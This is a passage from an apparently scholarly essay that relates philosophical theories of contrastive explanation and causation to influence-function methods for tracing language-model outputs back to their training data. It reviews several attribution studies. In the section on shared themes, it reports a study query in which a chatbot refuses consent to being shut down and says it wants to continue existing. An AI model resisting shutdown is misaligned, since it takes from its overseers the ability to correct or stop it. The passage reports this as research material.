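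Lipton also gives a practical reason to prefer contrastive questions. If a car is belching black smoke, many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal operation, so a mechanic who removes one of them may only stop the engine. It is better to fix whatever makes the car smoke rather than run normally. Removing training data carries a similar risk. When Yu and colleagues removed the examples that ranked highest for 50 facts, the model also got worse at other facts of the same kind.

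### Alternatives to the cause

Lipton's condition requires a foil only for the effect. In *Contrastive Causation* (2005), Schaffer argues that causation itself is a relation with four places: c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*, where c and e are the actual cause and effect, and C\* and E\* are sets of alternatives to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* discusses this view alongside two simpler ones, one with alternatives only to the effect and one with alternatives only to the cause.

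When there is one alternative on each side, the claim that c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\* is true, roughly, if e\* would have happened had c\* happened. In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer applies this test to a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" makes the train crash, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive rather than crash. Setting it to local rather than express did not cause that, because they would have arrived either way, but it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

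The measured effect of a training text also depends on what the text is compared with. The leave-one-out effect compares training on the text with training on nothing in its place, but the text can also be compared with a replacement. Schaffer (2011) argues in *Contrastive Causation in the Law* that when a court decides whether a breach of duty caused damage, it compares the breach with lawful conduct, not merely with the absence of the breach. The matching comparison for a false post is a training set that contains a true version of the post. In the Sydney example, deleting post C, whose contrastive score is 8, would shift the comparison by 8, while replacing it with article B, whose score is −4, would shift it by 12.

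### Is the contrast essential?

Dennis Temple objected in 1988 that "P rather than Q" means only "P and not Q". On this view, we explain P in the ordinary way and, if P rules out Q, add that Q could not also have happened. Lipton replies that this would make the choice of foil, Q, irrelevant whenever the two outcomes exclude each other. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude against Christie and Williams, and Johnson and Williams both run especially well in thin air. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams.

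For a language model, Temple's view would make the log-probability of "Sydney" the target, whether or not the question mentions "Canberra". The two can't both be the next token, so "Sydney and not Canberra" has exactly the same probability as "Sydney". Temple could accept that the contrastive score is a different number but deny that "rather than" refers to it. The engineer still needs that score to tell article B from post C.

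Other philosophers accept that explanation is contrastive but deny that causation is. On Lewis's broad notion of a cause, the oxygen in the air is as much a cause of a forest fire as the lightning is, and the topic of conversation determines which one is worth mentioning. Schaffer replies that forest rangers would flatly deny that oxygen caused the fire, whereas truths that are merely irrelevant don't usually sound false. In *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996), Hitchcock also treats ordinary causal claims as contrastive and gives a single account of contrast in causation and explanation, within a theory that defines causes in terms of probability.

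Montminy and Russo (2015) defend the two-place view in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*. They hold that c causes e if some relevant change to c would have led to a significantly different e. General human interests and norms help determine which changes are relevant, but the interests of the people in a particular conversation do not.

Montminy and Russo also reject a well-known argument for contrast. An assassin called Captain yells "Fire!" to an assistant, who shoots, but the victim hears the yell, ducks and survives. Robert Northcott argued in 2008 that whether the yell caused the victim to survive depends on the contrast. The yell made no difference if a crowd was about to carry the victim out of range, but it saved the victim if Captain had otherwise planned to give a silent signal. Montminy and Russo answer that these are two different stories, so it is no surprise that they have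 different causes. That is a good reply to Northcott, but it doesn't apply to the railway switch, where the events stay the same and only the comparison changes.

Attribution doesn't require settling this dispute. A training text has the same effect on the parameters whatever the target, and a defender of two-place causation can treat that effect as the causal fact and the target as a choice about which part of it to report. But the two-place notion alone would be of little use to an engineer. Nearly every text changes the probability of "Sydney" at least slightly, and excluding insignificant changes would shorten the list of texts without ranking those that remain.

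There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a score can avoid contrast altogether. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Since the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p, it follows that

$$\sum_j p_j\,\nabla\log p_j=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla\log p_y=\sum_j p_j\left(\nabla\log p_y-\nabla\log p_j\right)$$

The bracket on the right is the gradient of a contrastive target, with token j as the foil. A text's plain score for "Sydney" is therefore a weighted average of its contrastive scores against every token in the vocabulary, with the model's own probabilities as the weights. ("Sydney" itself is in the average and contributes zero.)

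This explains article B's score of 6 in the Sydney example. Suppose "Sydney" has a probability of 0.6, "Canberra" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. B's contrastive score is −4 against "Canberra" and, given that example's gradients, averages 72 against everything else. The weighted average is 0.3 × (−4) + 0.1 × 72 = 6. B ranks high for "Sydney" almost entirely because it favors "Sydney" over words that aren't Australian cities.

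Lipton thinks that "Why E rather than not-E?" is often too vague to answer, because an event can fail to happen in many ways. A language model's probabilities remove the vagueness by giving each alternative output a weight, but those weights may have little to do with what the analyst wants to know.

### What the subtraction captures

The contrastive score and Lipton's condition don't always agree. The scores in this table are invented:

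| What the training text does | Score for the output | Score for the foil | Contrastive score | Lipton's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both equally | 3 | 3 | 0 | Not met |
| Only lowers the foil | 0 | −3 | 3 | Not met as worded |
| Raises the foil more than the output | 6 | 10 | −4 | Not met |
| Raises only the output | 3 | 0 | 3 | Met, unless a matching text supports the foil |

A training text that makes an output and its foil more likely by the same amount is like Lewis's wish to see his friends, because it is a cause of the output but would equally have been a cause of the foil. Subtracting its effect on the foil from its effect on the output gives zero, and by Lipton's condition the text doesn't explain why the model produced one rather than the other.

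A text that only makes the foil less probable has a positive contrastive score, but it fails Lipton's condition as he worded it because it isn't a cause of the actual output. Van Fraassen's account fits the contrastive score better here, since it lets an answer favor the topic by making close competitors less probable without changing the topic's own probability. Schaffer's test can also give a positive result. If the model would have written "Canberra" without the text, then the text's presence rather than its absence caused "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". It seems reasonable to prefer the contrastive score in this case, because an engineer would want to find a text that makes a model less likely to give the right answer.

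A text that makes the output more likely but the foil even more likely fails Lipton's condition because it makes no difference in the output's favor. Subtracting the text's influence on the foil from its influence on the output gives it a negative score, which counts in the foil's favor. Adding up these scores also offers an answer to Lipton's problem of several causes that work against each other, but the sum is only as accurate as the influence approximation.

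Adding scores matters most when a text raises only the output's probability. Suppose the training data contain a post that names Sydney as the capital and an equally influential article that names Canberra. As in the case of the two invitations, the article is the event that corresponds to the post, so by Lipton's condition the post doesn't explain why the model preferred "Sydney". But the post's score is 3 whether or not the article exists, as long as the gradients and the Hessian stay the same. A single text's contrastive score therefore works like Lewis's test, and Lipton's objection to Lewis applies to it. To meet the objection, the engineer has to look at both ends of the ranking. If the post scores 3 and the article −3, the two cancel, and something else must explain the model's preference.

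Influence scores avoid a problem that van Fraassen found in an earlier theory by Bengt Hansson. Hansson proposed that a good answer, once assumed, makes the topic more probable than the average member of the contrast class. But nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by this standard vitamin C would explain the recovery even if it had no effect. A text that changes nothing has an influence score of zero, however probable the output was.

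A single foil may also be a poor substitute for a whole contrast class. Van Fraassen imagines 1,000 possible outcomes. Ten of them, including the one that happened, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. New information then lowers the actual outcome's probability to 0.090 and puts every other outcome at about 0.001. Van Fraassen counts this as favoring the actual outcome, even though its probability fell, because it is now far more probable than any other.

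In this case, the margin rises from 0 to about 4.6 against each of the nine alternatives that were previously just as likely, but falls from about 9.2 to 4.6 against each of the other 990. Van Fraassen judges the overall effect partly by the smallest lead over any alternative, which suggests that an analyst who can use only one foil should choose the strongest competitor.

Chatbots often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the output may not be the most probable one. Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* argues that a probabilistic hypothesis can't explain why one thing happened rather than another if it makes the first no more probable than the second. Suppose the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, and the random draw produced "Sydney". By Sober's standard,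 those probabilities don't explain why the model wrote "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". Training texts can explain why "Sydney" had a probability as high as 0.4, and a contrastive score will still rank those texts, but the random draw determined which of the two the model wrote.

### Two outputs or two prompts

"Sydney" and "Canberra" are incompatible answers to a single prompt, whereas Smith and Jones could both have had paresis. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the comparison of Smith with Jones a contrast of parallels. The same outcomes were possible for both men, the actual outcomes differ, and one generalization, linking paresis to syphilis, explains both outcomes.

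The equivalent for a chatbot is a comparison between prompts. Suppose the chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia but correctly names Ottawa as the capital of Canada, whose largest city is Toronto. An engineer might ask why it made the largest-city mistake for one country and not the other. A suitable target is the difference between two margins:

$$f=\big[\log p(\text{Sydney})-\log p(\text{Canberra})\big]_{\text{Australia}}-\big[\log p(\text{Toronto})-\log p(\text{Ottawa})\big]_{\text{Canada}}$$

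A text that leads the model to expect capitals to be large cities may raise both margins equally, in which case its effects cancel. A post that calls Sydney the capital keeps a positive score. If the training data contain no similar posts about Toronto, Lipton's condition fits well, because both cases are actual and the Toronto case lacks the corresponding cause.

Lipton observes that a compatible foil holds fixed everything the two cases have in common, including similarities nobody has noticed. This makes the question more precise, but it can also hide a cause. The comparison with Canada excludes the texts from which the model learned its general expectation about large cities, and the engineer needs those texts if the goal is to correct that expectation. Similarly, a comparison with other dry countries leaves the drought out of an explanation of the famine.

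Temple's reading gives a different target here, because "Sydney" for Australia no longer rules out "Toronto" for Canada. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of these two mistakes. If the model generates the answers independently, the log-probability of making the first mistake and not the second is log p₁ + log(1−p₂), and its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p_1-\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\,\nabla\log p_2$$

This is a subtraction after all, but the foil's weight depends on p₂, the probability of the second mistake. The weight is 1 when p₂ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p₂ is 0.01, so the comparison with Canada almost disappears if the model was already nearly certain of "Ottawa".

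Lipton suspects that a compatible foil is usually a substitute. We want to know how Smith's past would have differed if Smith had stayed healthy, but we can't observe that, so we look at Jones. The substitute is less necessary with a language model, because the model assigns a probability to "Canberra" after the same prompt that led it to write "Sydney".

Lipton's question is still hard to answer, though, because it involves working back from a different outcome to the history that would have led to it, and many different training sets would have led to "Canberra". Influence scores estimate how far each change to the data would move the model toward "Canberra", but not which of those changes would have been made if the model had answered correctly.

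## Explaining the whole response

The simplest target has no foil and covers everything the model wrote. If the prompt is x and the response consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the target is the log-probability of the full response given the prompt:

$$f(\theta)=\log p(y\mid x;\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\theta)$$

The prompt affects every term in the sum, but the sum has no terms for the prompt's own tokens. A training text therefore gets no credit for making the user's question more likely.

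The whole response is the default target because the analyst doesn't have to decide what matters in it by marking a span, choosing a foil or naming a trait. The same code works for a poem, a proof or a refusal.

Explaining the whole response means finding what made that exact text likely after the prompt. "Sydney is Australia's capital" makes the same false claim as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", but it is a different text with a different gradient. The target also includes every word of the response, even those irrelevant to the behavior being investigated.

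The model under study doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text. Grosse and colleagues took many of their responses from a chatbot, then computed the scores on smaller models that had not been fine-tuned for conversation. They say their results concern how a response became part of a model's repertoire before fine-tuning, not why the chatbot gave that response rather than another.

### What dominates the sum

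Each token in a response adds a term to the score, so three sentences of polite introduction can outweigh a one-word answer. Longer responses also tend to have larger scores, which makes scores hard to compare between responses. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by dividing each score by the response's information content, −log p(y | x). The correction doesn't change the ranking of training examples for any single response.

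Tokens don't all count equally, because each token's gradient contains the factor 1−p. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and a token with a probability of 0.3 has a weight of 0.7, which is 70 times as large. Boilerplate that the model predicts almost perfectly therefore adds little per token. But the uncertain tokens aren't necessarily the important ones. Suppose a chatbot could open with "Great question!", "Sure!" or "Of course!", and "Great" has a probability of 0.3 while "Sydney" has 0.99. The greeting then has far more weight than the false claim.

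Features that run through the whole response, such as its language, tone and layout, have a further advantage. Suppose each token's gradient is the sum of a part s that all the tokens share and a part uₜ of its own, and that these parts are all at right angles to each other. Then

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s+u_t)\Big\rVert^2=T^2\lVert s\rVert^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert u_t\rVert^2$$

When the token gradients are added up, the shared part of the squared length grows with the square of the number of tokens, while the individual parts grow linearly. If the shared part makes up 4% of each token's squared gradient length, it makes up 81% of the total for a response of 100 tokens. Real gradients don't divide this neatly, but Grosse and colleagues expect a similar pattern, in which parts that reflect grammatical roles may be mostly independent from token to token, while parts that reflect the overall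 topic persist through a text.

The inverse Hessian partly counteracts this. Many training texts share the common features of prose, so the training loss is sensitive to parameter changes that affect those features, and the inverse Hessian gives those changes less weight. In an 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that the top-ranked texts clearly shared words with the query when they used EK-FAC, but had no noticeable relation to it when they used plain gradient products.

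### From shared words to shared themes

Before Grosse and colleagues' 2023 study, no one had applied influence functions to models with more than about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues studied four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most queries, they searched at least 10 million training passages of 512 tokens each.

In their best-known query, a user tells the chatbot that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. It refuses and says that it would like to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 top-ranked passages share short strings of words with this reply but have little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passages share few words with the reply but have a related theme. Other queries gave similar results:

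| Response | Highly ranked passage, 810 million parameters | Highly ranked passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to be shut down | A history of colonial churches "existing under their own authority" | A story in which a computer named Hal wants its crew to stay |
| Rejects a deal that trades safety for helpfulness | A comment on parody that contains "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing an AI agent's objectives |
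| Solves a word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips in an elevator accident | A passage that adds up numbers of friends |
| Describes Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about a Grammy nomination for the band Nickelback | A satire about Brexit |

The target is the same in both columns, so it can't by itself explain the difference. Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models generalize more abstractly. The weight given to each word may also contribute, since an unusual name is likely to be harder for a small model to predict and so gets more weight. The parody mentions Nickelback, and the Nickelback post has a score of 2.57 for the smallest model. By the influence estimate, adding another copy of that post to the training data would make the whole response about 13 times as likely. But the post would hardly explain why the model wrote a parody instead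 of refusing.

These examples may make the rankings look more thematic than they are. Grosse and colleagues left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because such passages often seemed irrelevant. They don't know whether these passages' scores are errors or reflect real influence. If a single rare word accounts for much of a response's gradient, a passage that matters only for that word may be a correct result when the target is the whole response. For some queries they also showed the second, third or fourth passage instead of the first. However, paid workers who reviewed the top passages for seven queries found most of them relevant.

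No single training passage explained much of a typical response. Among eight queries to the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1, while the responses' log-probabilities were much further from zero. But when the response was an excerpt from the Gettysburg Address or the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the 100 top-ranked passages all contained nearly identical text. The whole response is a suitable target when someone suspects copying, because they want to explain the exact sequence of words.

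Explaining the whole response is less suitable for finding all the training text that supports a claim, as an experiment with word order shows. Grosse and colleagues used the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the invented answer "Zorald Pfaff", and computed influence scores for artificial training texts they had written. Paraphrases that put the office before the name consistently scored high. When the name came first, the score dropped, and removing the words about the presidency made no further difference, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone.

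The same happened with translation. A text that gives English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for a text containing only Mandarin.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents words it has already read in its lower layers and words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so training on one order doesn't update the other. They caution that full training might still transfer knowledge between the two orders. Either way, a document can state the same fact as a response and get almost no credit for it.

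If an analyst wants to find passages that share the response's themes rather than its wording, computing the scores from only the model's middle layers can help, and the target can stay the same. Grosse and colleagues compared scores from the lower, middle and upper thirds of the layers. The top passages tended to share phrases with the response when they used the lower or upper third, and to discuss related ideas when they used the middle third. For the answer "the Consumer Price Index", the top passage for the middle layers discussed several other economic indicators but never mentioned that index.

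### Comparison with text search

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) tested how closely influence scores agree with BM25, the text-search baseline. They generated 100 prompts with Google's language model Gemini, checked them by hand, and collected responses from six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. For each response, they ranked 100,000 training documents once with EK-FAC and once with BM25.

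For OLMo2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their documents in common, compared with about 0.1% for two unrelated rankings. The overlap ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the query. When Anders and colleagues dropped the Hessian and used plain gradient products, the overlap fell to 1%. The more accurate influence estimate therefore agrees more with text search. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that EK-FAC's top passages shared words with the query, while those from plain gradients did not.

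The agreement is also lopsided. About 34% of BM25's top 100 documents were in influence's top 1,000, but only 28% of influence's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000. Anders and colleagues also mixed the 100 most influential documents for each query with 100 random ones and used BM25 to tell them apart. It scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using influence to pick out BM25's top documents worked better, at 0.83. Researchers often use text search to make a shortlist and then compute influence scores only for the documents on it. A shortlist based on shared words can therefore miss many of the documents that influence scores would have ranked highest.

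Two choices in this experiment could affect the overlap. Anders and colleagues used the loss on the prompt and response together, so they were also explaining the user's words. They also ranked documents by the absolute size of the score, which mixes texts that made the response less likely with texts that made it more likely. Signed scores for the response alone might overlap with BM25 more or less than theirs did.

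### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used the whole-response target to ask whether language models solve math problems by retrieving answers or by applying methods. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million documents sampled from the training data the models shared.

Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions were chosen so that each model got half of them right. The reasoning questions were of types the model solved at least 80% of the time: two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The target was the full response, including the steps the model wrote out before its answer.

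Documents containing the answer ranked highly much more often for factual questions than for reasoning questions. At least one appeared in the top 500 for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions the figures were 7.4% and 0%, even though Ruis and colleagues also counted cases where separate documents supplied the individual steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, a partial search of the sample did find a document containing one of the steps, but it ranked below the top 500.

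Instead, the highly ranked documents often showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations. Such documents reached the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. The same documents also tended to matter for different slope questions. For the smaller model, document scores for two slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 across all 5 million documents, compared with 0.06 for two factual questions. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models learned general procedures from these documents.

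The choice of target may account for part of the contrast. In a worked solution, most of the words describe the method, and a capable model can predict the final number almost perfectly once it has written the steps, so the number adds little to the sum. In a short factual reply, the answer makes up much more of the text and may be hard to predict. This could be partly why documents containing the answer rank lower for reasoning questions, even if the model had memorized some of the calculations. Scoring only the numbers in each solution would help separate the effect of the target from a lack of memorization.

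Format could also explain the correlations. To test this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that resemble the real ones but need no reasoning, such as one that gives the slope of a line and then asks for it. For the smaller model, the scores for this slope control had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the scores for the real slope questions, and the other controls mostly showed no correlation either. This is good evidence that a shared topic and similar prompts aren't enough to produce the correlations. But the target is the whole response, and the slope control doesn't hold the response's format fixed, because the response to it is shorter and lacks the numbered steps of a real solution.

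Their other results suggest that format does matter in some cases. The highest correlation between two factual questions, 0.63, was between one asking for the chemical symbol for gold and one asking for the name of a housefly's larva. Both responses are single short sentences ending in a quoted word. For linear equations, only 34 of 190 pairs of questions were more strongly correlated than the strongest correlation with a question of another kind, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features mostly explain those correlations. For the larger model's slope questions, 138 of 190 pairs met the same criterion, so the evidence for procedures is strongest there.

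They also checked whether log-probability is a reasonable substitute for accuracy, which has no usable gradient. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the training without the 2,000 highest-scoring ones. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. But the answers in that test are one or a few words long, so the whole response is nearly the same as the answer. The result doesn't show that log-probability works as well for long replies.

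### Answer format against task

To separate format from content, an experiment has to vary them independently. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, did this by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks so that each could be answered in seven formats. The benchmarks cover trivia, reading comprehension, school math, science and predicting the output of code. The formats fall into three classes:

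- two-way judgments (True/False or Yes/No)
- a choice among four options (labeled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d)
- a short piece of structured text in the JSON data format

This gave 35 datasets, and they took 64 examples from each. For every example, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer, then compared the gradients by cosine similarity. They left out the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back, so that shared vocabulary couldn't directly make the gradients similar.

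Individual examples are noisy, which lowers the average cosine between two datasets even if their typical gradients point the same way. Kim and colleagues correct for this by dividing the average cosine between datasets A and B by the geometric mean of the averages within each:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

If the average cosine were 0.25 within each dataset and 0.10 between them, for example, the corrected value would be 0.4.

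Datasets from different benchmarks that shared an answer format had a corrected cosine near 0.4. Two versions of the same benchmark in different classes of format had a value near 0, about the same as datasets that shared neither a task nor a format class. So a math problem answered "B" produced a gradient more like that of a science question answered "B" than like that of a math problem answered "True". The pattern held for eight models from four families, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and throughout pretraining and later fine-tuning.

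These gradients cover only the answer, so neither long introductions nor the wording of the prompt causes the result. Shortening the target doesn't by itself remove format, because even a one-letter answer has one.

The experiment is narrower than its title suggests. Two trivia questions test the same ability but may have no facts in common, so a low similarity between them doesn't show that gradients fail to reflect a shared fact. Kim and colleagues also compared plain gradients, without the inverse Hessian that might reduce the weight of common formats. The corrected cosine describes the typical gradients of whole datasets, while attribution ranks individual examples.

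They then looked for the same effect in LESS, a method that chooses fine-tuning data by comparing the gradients of candidate examples with those of a target benchmark. Its developers had released the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three benchmarks. Kim and colleagues sorted these examples by answer format and compared each format's share of the selection with its share of the pool. The last column below multiplies their figures to show roughly how much of each selection had the benchmark's own format:

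| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of pool | Over-representation | Implied share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | Written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

Each selection favors its target's format, but for the first two benchmarks most of the chosen examples still have a different format. The BBH figure also depends on labeling, and falls to 1.7 if every example from the pool's reasoning collection counts as written-out reasoning. Unlike the experiment with 35 datasets, this comparison can't fully separate format from content, because examples with written-out reasoning may also teach reasoning.

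### Is format part of the behavior?

A defender of the whole-response target can reply that format is part of the model's behavior. If a chatbot answers every question with a bulleted list, the texts it learned this from are a correct and possibly useful explanation. Format can also affect performance. A model that can identify the right answer to a multiple-choice question may still lose the point if it replies with a paragraph. Kim and colleagues accept that training data in the matching format often raises benchmark scores, but they dispute the usual interpretation of gradient similarity.

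This is a good defense of LESS as a way to improve a score, but a weaker defense of LESS's claim that the gradients identify examples of the necessary reasoning skills, because the gains could come partly from learning how to present an answer. Kim and colleagues suggest putting a whole pool of examples into one format and checking whether the selections then depend more on content and lead to better fine-tuning. They have not yet run that experiment.

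For a single response, the defense of explaining the whole depends on the question. The engineer in the Sydney example wants to explain a false claim, so a text that taught the model to open with "Great question!" doesn't help, even if its score is accurate. The total score doesn't show how much of it comes from the greeting. Comparing the response with a foil that has the same greeting and layout would cancel much of that influence. The target could also be a concept vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that represents one trait, instead of the exact wording.

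The engineer can keep the default and still test for the problem by scoring a second response with the same greeting and sentence structure but an unrelated, correct claim, such as "Great question! The chemical symbol for gold is Au." If many of the same texts rank at the top for both responses, those texts probably explain the style. The second response adds little computation, because Grosse and colleagues found that they could compress the target gradients enough to hold hundreds in memory and score them all in one pass through the training data.

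## Explaining one part of the response

An engineer who wants to explain only the false claim can leave the greeting out of the target. Let S be the positions of the tokens that make up the claim. The span target is the log-probability of those tokens, each given the prompt and everything the model had already written:

$$f_S(\theta)=\sum_{t\in S}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\theta)$$

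The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens in the span and 0 for the rest. The engineer runs the model on the prompt and the complete response, multiplies each token's loss by its mask, and computes the gradient of the sum. Tokens with a mask of 0 add no loss of their own, but they remain in the model's context. Deleting them would change the behavior being explained, because "Sydney" isn't a false claim without "The capital of Australia is" before it.

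A training text consists of tokens too, and its loss is also a sum over them. The unnormalized influence score therefore splits in two directions:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,y)=\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\mathcal{I}(z_s,y_t)$$

A span target selects tokens from the response. Selecting tokens from the training text is a separate choice, which helps a reader see which part of a document matters but doesn't change the behavior being explained. Yu and colleagues, for example, scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens for one-token answers. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compares the log-probability of each training token under two updated versions of the model. In one example, this picks out the phrase "centered on the city of Rome".

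### Tracing one-word answers

The simplest span is a short answer directly after the prompt. Chang and colleagues turned 5,415 facts into prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and summed the loss only over the answer, "USA". For their main results, the target was the correct answer even when the model would have given a different one, which is possible because a target can be any text to which the model assigns a probability.

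They then searched the full training set of their 8-billion-parameter model and judged the ten top-ranked passages for each fact in two ways. A separate model checked whether any of the passages stated the fact. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the answer's probability rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
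|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko (compares texts by meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the model's prediction. The clearest evidence comes from a smaller search over encyclopedia sentences, where Chang and colleagues already knew which sentences stated each fact. Training on those sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 points for the sentences TrackStar chose.

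A text that states a fact may have little effect because the model has already learned the fact. The supporting sentences added only 0.32 points for facts the model got right, compared with 1.10 for facts it got wrong. Wording also matters. Grosse and colleagues found that a sentence has much less influence when it gives the same two names in the opposite order.

A text can also influence the prediction without stating the fact. One prompt asks where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the model correctly answers "Addis Ababa". The top passage is about another man named Alemayehu, a political scientist who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after", the top passage is about a place called Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw. Chang and colleagues describe such passages as supporting the model's priors, its expectations about names, common answers and types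 of relation. Overall, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

If the model guessed "Addis Ababa" from an Ethiopian first name, then a passage about another person named Alemayehu is a better explanation than an obituary of Alemayehu Shumye that had no effect on the model. But some of the passages are noise. When the model wrongly said that "Présent" is English, one highly ranked passage repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" over and over. Chang and colleagues suspect that repetition lets many weak connections add up to a large score.

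The test with one extra training step also favors gradient methods somewhat, because it measures how a passage would change the finished model, which is close to what those methods estimate. It doesn't measure how the passage affected the model during training. For the most common facts, fewer of the top passages stated the fact. Chang and colleagues think one reason may be that the model learned these facts early and their gradients have since shrunk.

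They also traced 1,592 wrong answers, using each wrong answer as the target. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer, but many of these answers were defensible. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Most of the other wrong answers seemed to be guesses from partial information. The engineer looking into "Sydney" may therefore find no post that calls Sydney the capital, only many texts that associate Sydney with Australia.

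### What comes before the span

In these tests the model writes nothing before the answer. In a longer response, a span target holds the earlier text fixed, and the mistake may be in that earlier text.

Suppose a user asks where Australia's parliament meets, and the chatbot writes, "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Parliament meets in the capital, so it meets in Sydney." The premise is false, but the conclusion follows from it. The log-probability of the two together is

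$$\log p(\text{premise, answer}\mid x)=\log p(\text{premise}\mid x)+\log p(\text{answer}\mid x,\text{premise})$$

An engineer who marks only the final "Sydney" keeps the second term. A training text scores well on that term if it makes the model better at drawing conclusions from what it has just written.

Here is a made-up example of what can go wrong. Suppose the model starts from "Sydney" 60% of the time and from "Canberra" 40% of the time, and its answer matches either premise 90% of the time. Putting extra weight on a post that calls Sydney the capital makes the model start from "Sydney" 65% of the time, while extra weight on a logic textbook makes its answer match its premise 95% of the time.

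| Probability of | Original model | More weight on the post | More weight on the textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| The premise "Sydney" | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| The answer "Sydney", given that premise | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Both | 54% | 58.5% | 57% |
| The answer "Sydney" after either premise | 58% | 62% | 59% |

When the answer is the target, the textbook gets all the credit and the post gets none. Yet the textbook barely changes how often the chatbot gives the wrong answer, because it makes the model follow both true and false premises more closely. If the model started from "Canberra" 60% of the time, the textbook would lower the rate of wrong answers from 42% to 41%. Deleting the textbook would damage the model's reasoning and leave the false belief in place.

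Real gradients don't separate this cleanly. The post might also get some credit for the final "Sydney" because it makes the word more likely. But once "Sydney" appears in the premise, the model can predict it almost perfectly in the conclusion, which shrinks that token's gradient. The remaining gradient may mostly reflect texts from which the model learned to repeat names from earlier in a passage.

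Targeting the premise finds the post, and is the better choice when the later steps are sound. If a response correctly names Canberra as the capital but then concludes that parliament meets in Sydney, targeting the premise would miss the mistake, so the answer is the right target. Targeting both covers either case, but in the example the textbook still gets nearly as much credit as the post, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which of the two taught the model something false.

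The last row of the table is closest to what the engineer wants to know: how likely is the wrong answer, however the model gets there? Write c for everything the model might write before the answer a. Then

$$\nabla\log p(a\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x,a)\,\big[\nabla\log p(c\mid x)+\nabla\log p(a\mid x,c)\big]$$

The bracket is the gradient for everything up to and including the answer, and the sum averages it over the ways of reaching that answer. There are too many of these to list, but the engineer can generate many responses, keep those that end in "Sydney", and average their scores. Averaging tends to remove the greeting's effect on the score without a mask. If the greeting doesn't affect the answer, a text that makes one greeting more likely makes the others less likely, and these effects cancel over enough responses.

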